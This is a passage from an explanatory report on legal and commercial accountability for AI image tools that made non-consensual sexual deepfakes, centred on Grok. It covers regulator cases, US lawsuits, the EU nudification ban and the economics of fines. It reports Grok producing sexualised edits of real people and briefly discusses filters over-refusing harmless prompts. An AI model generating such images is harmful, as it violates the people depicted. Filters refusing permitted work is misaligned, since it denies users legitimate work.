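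Safeguards on a new open model may still prevent some abuse, although sceptics call them pointless while Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion remain available. Kamachee and colleagues compare this to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find the copies. The comparison is imperfect, because a film pirate can buy the film, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative. But many of the people who make such fakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and some would probably give up if the first few tools refused.

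The sceptics' argument also gets weaker as models improve. Old models stay in circulation, but their videos will look crude next to videos from newer ones. If developers safeguard the newer models well, people without the skill to retrain them will only be able to make less convincing fakes.

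## What does a lapse cost the company responsible?

The consequences for xAI have been small so far. Three countries blocked Grok for a few weeks after it flooded X with sexualised images, and the company is now paying many lawyers. The large penalties were still undecided eleven months later. Good safeguards cost little compared with the maximum fines, but regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a fine comes years after the extra traffic the lapse brought.

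### Where the cases over Grok stand

Governments in Southeast Asia acted fastest. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, and the Philippines followed within days. All three had restored access by early February, after the company promised better controls. Governments can impose a block within days because nobody has to prove a breach first, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the product harmlessly.

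The slower cases could cost far more. The table shows the main ones.

| Case | Latest known state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Open since 12 January, no finding by mid-October | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | Undecided on 3 December | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
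| State of Virginia | Filed on 23 November | $2,500 per wilful violation, plus restitution and return of gains |
| State of Oregon | Filed on 23 November | $25,000 per wilful violation, plus return of gains |
| Proposed class action by women depicted | Going ahead in California after a ruling in September | Not fixed in advance |

Ofcom is investigating whether X protected its British users from illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports one concrete result, that some accounts without proof of age could open pornography X had supposedly restricted to adults. X fixed this, and in October Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. Before it can find against X, Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

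The investigation doesn't cover xAI because Ofcom decided in February that the company was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a guide by the law firm Katten, explains that British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post. A chatbot that talks only to its user can fall outside the law if it doesn't search several websites and can't make pornography. Ofcom can therefore pursue the site where the pictures spread, but has much less power over the separate app where people made them in private.

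The European Commission's case also depends on whether X is responsible for assessing Grok's risks. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had published three annual risk reports and that none mentioned Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid scrutiny of a risky feature by assigning it to a sister company.

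A decision in the Grok case may be a long way off. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and took 31 months to publish preliminary findings on scam advertisements, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At the same pace, the Grok case, which began in January 2026, would reach preliminary findings in August 2028. The Commission can move faster, but it still took two years to fine X €120 million, in December 2025, over its verification badges and other transparency failures.

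### What the American suits claim

Virginia and Oregon are the first states to sue SpaceX over Grok, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX is a defendant because it now owns xAI. Both states are suing under ordinary consumer protection law. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), they allege that the companies misled people about how well the safeguards worked. Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice.

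Oregon's extra claim matters because a suit over misleading promises can only be brought against a company that made promises. If that were the only legal risk, companies would be safest publishing as little as possible about their safeguards, which is roughly what xAI already does. OpenAI's long system cards would then expose it to more lawsuits than publishing nothing.

How much the companies might pay depends on what a court counts as one violation. If a Virginia court found 20 wilfully misleading statements, the maximum at $2,500 each would be $50,000, which is trivial for SpaceX. But *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, presents the suit as seeking justice for millions of Virginians with X accounts. If the court counted one violation for each of a million account holders, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Oregon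 wants each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic counted separately, which would keep the total nearer the low end unless there were very many.

A court order could matter more than a fine, because it could require specific changes to Grok and stay in force long after the company had paid.

The women suing in California have won two procedural rulings. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that in July a federal judge let them keep their names private because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in September the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable. Another proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that the company trained Grok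 on abusive pictures it had generated. If that were proved, the fault would lie in the model as well as in its filters.

xAI's own suit against a user, a South Carolina man, points the other way. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company was at the same time facing suits that made the opposite argument. Both arguments can be right. A user who deliberately makes abusive pictures is at fault, and so is a company that sells an editor with no effective rule against them.

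### Which laws apply, and to whom

The laws on intimate images divide responsibility between the person who makes or posts a picture, the site that hosts it and the company that built the generator. None of them explicitly requires a company to red-team a generator before release.

| Law | User | Host | Model's maker | Check required before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Must not publish intimate images without consent | Must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | No specific duty | None |
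| Online Safety Act (UK) | No specific duty here | Must assess risks and act against illegal images | Only if its product is a covered service | Risk assessment before a significant change |
| British intimate-image offences | Must not make, request or share such images | Covered by the Online Safety Act | Must not supply tools designed for the purpose, under a 2025 bill | None |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | No specific duty here | Must assess and reduce risks, if very large | Only if its product is part of the platform | Risk assessment before a high-risk feature |
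| AI Act ban (EU) | Professional users must not use AI for this purpose | No separate duty | Must have adequate safeguards | No named test, but the safeguards must demonstrably work |
| AI Act marking rule (EU) | No duty under this rule | No duty under this rule | Must mark output as AI-made | None |

The Take It Down Act, a federal law from 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to run a service that removes such images within 48 hours of a complaint. The complaint must come from the victim or a representative, so the victim first has to find the picture. The law imposes no duty on a company whose app makes fakes in private and doesn't host them.

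In Britain, a user commits an offence by creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking someone else to, even if nobody shares it. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, targets the suppliers of "nudifying" tools and of models built to make child abuse images. Because it covers tools designed for abuse, it fits a specialised undressing app much better than a general product such as Grok. The bill would also let approved organisations test whether models can make child abuse images, which is otherwise hard to do legally. In September, Ofcom (2026) increased the pressure on hosts by warning technology firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

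The European and British platform laws come closest to requiring a check before release. Both require a platform to reassess its risks before a major change, and letting anyone edit a stranger's photograph with one click seems to be such a change. But a company could write the risk assessment without testing whether the product will undress someone in a photograph.

### The European ban on undressing tools

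The newest and strongest duty on makers comes from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

A maker breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the maker lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. For general products, the second test is what matters. A company can't avoid liability under it by prohibiting such images in its terms of service while the generator produces whatever users request.

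*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the lawmakers' explanation of the text, lists cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs as examples of suitable safeguards. The safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of abuse, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. A company would probably need red-teaming to demonstrate this. Under the recitals, the ban on child abuse material shouldn't stop legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a defence for it.

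However, much of what Grok made in January would have been legal under this ban. The ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and its recitals leave out partial nudity. It would cover something like the topless Taylor Swift video, but not Grok's bikini edits. Lawmakers limited it this way to protect uses such as virtual clothes fitting. A rule based on consent to any sexualised edit would have protected more women but would have been harder to apply.

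The ban is also awkward for developers of open-weight models. Anyone could switch off the safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion, and few people would call that a significant technical modification. A developer that relies on such a filter may therefore be in breach, while one that filters its training data has a much better defence. Under the recitals, authorities should take account of how a company releases its system, including open-source releases, so the outcome depends heavily on how strictly they read the text.

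Enforcement had barely begun by early December. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban started, though that is too soon to judge it. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission had demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta on how they keep such apps from spreading. Pressing them is sensible because a few large companies control how most people find apps.

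The fines are a weaker threat to small operators. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while for a small company it is whichever is lower. An undressing site with annual sales of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. An operator outside Europe might simply not pay.

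The marking rule requires makers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated pictures, video, sound and text, as far as technically feasible. It took effect in August for new systems, and older ones had until 2 December to comply. Breaking it can cost €15 million or 3% of turnover. A mark may help a newspaper identify a fake, but it doesn't help a woman whose classmates share a picture they already know is fake.

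### Did permissiveness pay?

X appears to have gained users' attention during the scandal. Conger and colleagues report that X's head of product said on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. The executive didn't mention the images, and other news in those days may have contributed, but the surge coincided with the busiest week of Grok's image editing.

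Virginia says the company wanted this result. Its complaint, quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), alleges that the defendants removed standard safeguards to bring a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. It calls weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. None of these accusations has been proven in court.

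Investors did not visibly punish xAI. It announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, in the middle of the surge, and SpaceX bought it the following month. The investors had probably agreed to most of the round before the scandal, so it shows only that the scandal didn't stop them. Three US senators asked Apple and Google in January to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed available.

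Commercial pressure can work when a company depends on another business that is willing to drop it. Payment processors got Civitai to ban models of real people within weeks. British law also lets Ofcom, in the most serious cases, ask a court to order advertisers and payment providers to stop serving a platform. That could hurt a company that relies on advertising and subscriptions more than a fine would.

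A company can also profit from adult material without tolerating abuse. On 14 January, Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow topless images of imaginary adults but not of real ones. If xAI had enforced that rule, it could have kept a large legal market while protecting the people most at risk.

### The fine and the safety team

Vergnolle writes that internal documents reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, or roughly 28 to 42 million per team member. A larger team would not have solved everything, but the company had plainly not reached the point where further safety work was too expensive.

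A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of safeguards with the expected penalty. If regulators impose a fine $F$ with probability $p$ after $t$ years, and the company discounts future money at a rate $r$, the fine costs it today

$$\frac{pF}{(1+r)^t}.$$

A hypothetical company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend $20 million a year on fifty more safety staff at $400,000 each. If it expects a 30% chance of a $50 million fine in three years and discounts at 10%, the expected penalty is worth about $11 million today. The company would therefore save money by not hiring the staff, even before counting any extra users. If the fine were 6% of revenue, or $600 million, the expected penalty would be worth about $135 million today, which is more than the staff would cost over those three years.

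The maximum fines are therefore high enough to change a large company's behaviour, but only if regulators impose a substantial share of the maximum and do so reasonably soon. Delay reduces the present value of a fine, but it matters more because it lowers the chance that the company ever pays. A company that expects years of appeals, a change of government or the American pressure on European regulators that Vergnolle describes may put that chance far below 30%.

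Making a company return its gains, as both states want, reduces the incentive more directly because the penalty grows with the profit. But the gains are hard to prove, because nobody outside the company knows how many people subscribed to Grok to undress someone in an image.

### Does liability make filters too strict?

Critics of these laws think they already push companies too far towards caution. A company whose generator makes a fake nude can be sued by the victim and fined by a regulator, but it faces neither risk when its filter refuses an artist's harmless request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has warned that the 48-hour deadline in the Take It Down Act will lead platforms to delete lawful material because they won't have time to check complaints.

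Suppose a company earns $m$ from a picture and expects to pay $L$ if the picture turns out to be illegal. It does best to refuse any request whose chance of producing an illegal picture is above $m/L$. If it earns 5 cents, that threshold is 1 in 2,000 with a liability of $100 and 1 in 50,000 with a liability of $2,500. Hardly any request to edit a photograph of a person in swimwear is that safe, so the company would refuse nearly all of them.

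This is a good argument against strict liability for every picture, but the European ban depends on whether the maker had reasonable and adequate safeguards, so one bad picture that gets past a good filter shouldn't put the company in breach. The Take It Down Act is more open to the criticism, since its deadline encourages platforms to delete first and check later. That affects what platforms host much more than which requests generators refuse.

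Liability is also a poor explanation for the refusals that researchers have measured. In the OVERT tests, filters often refused harmless prompts about fictional violence and crime, which carry almost no legal risk. Crude filters and fear of bad publicity explain these refusals better. And in 2025, the year the Take It Down Act became law, OpenAI and Google loosened their rules on public figures.
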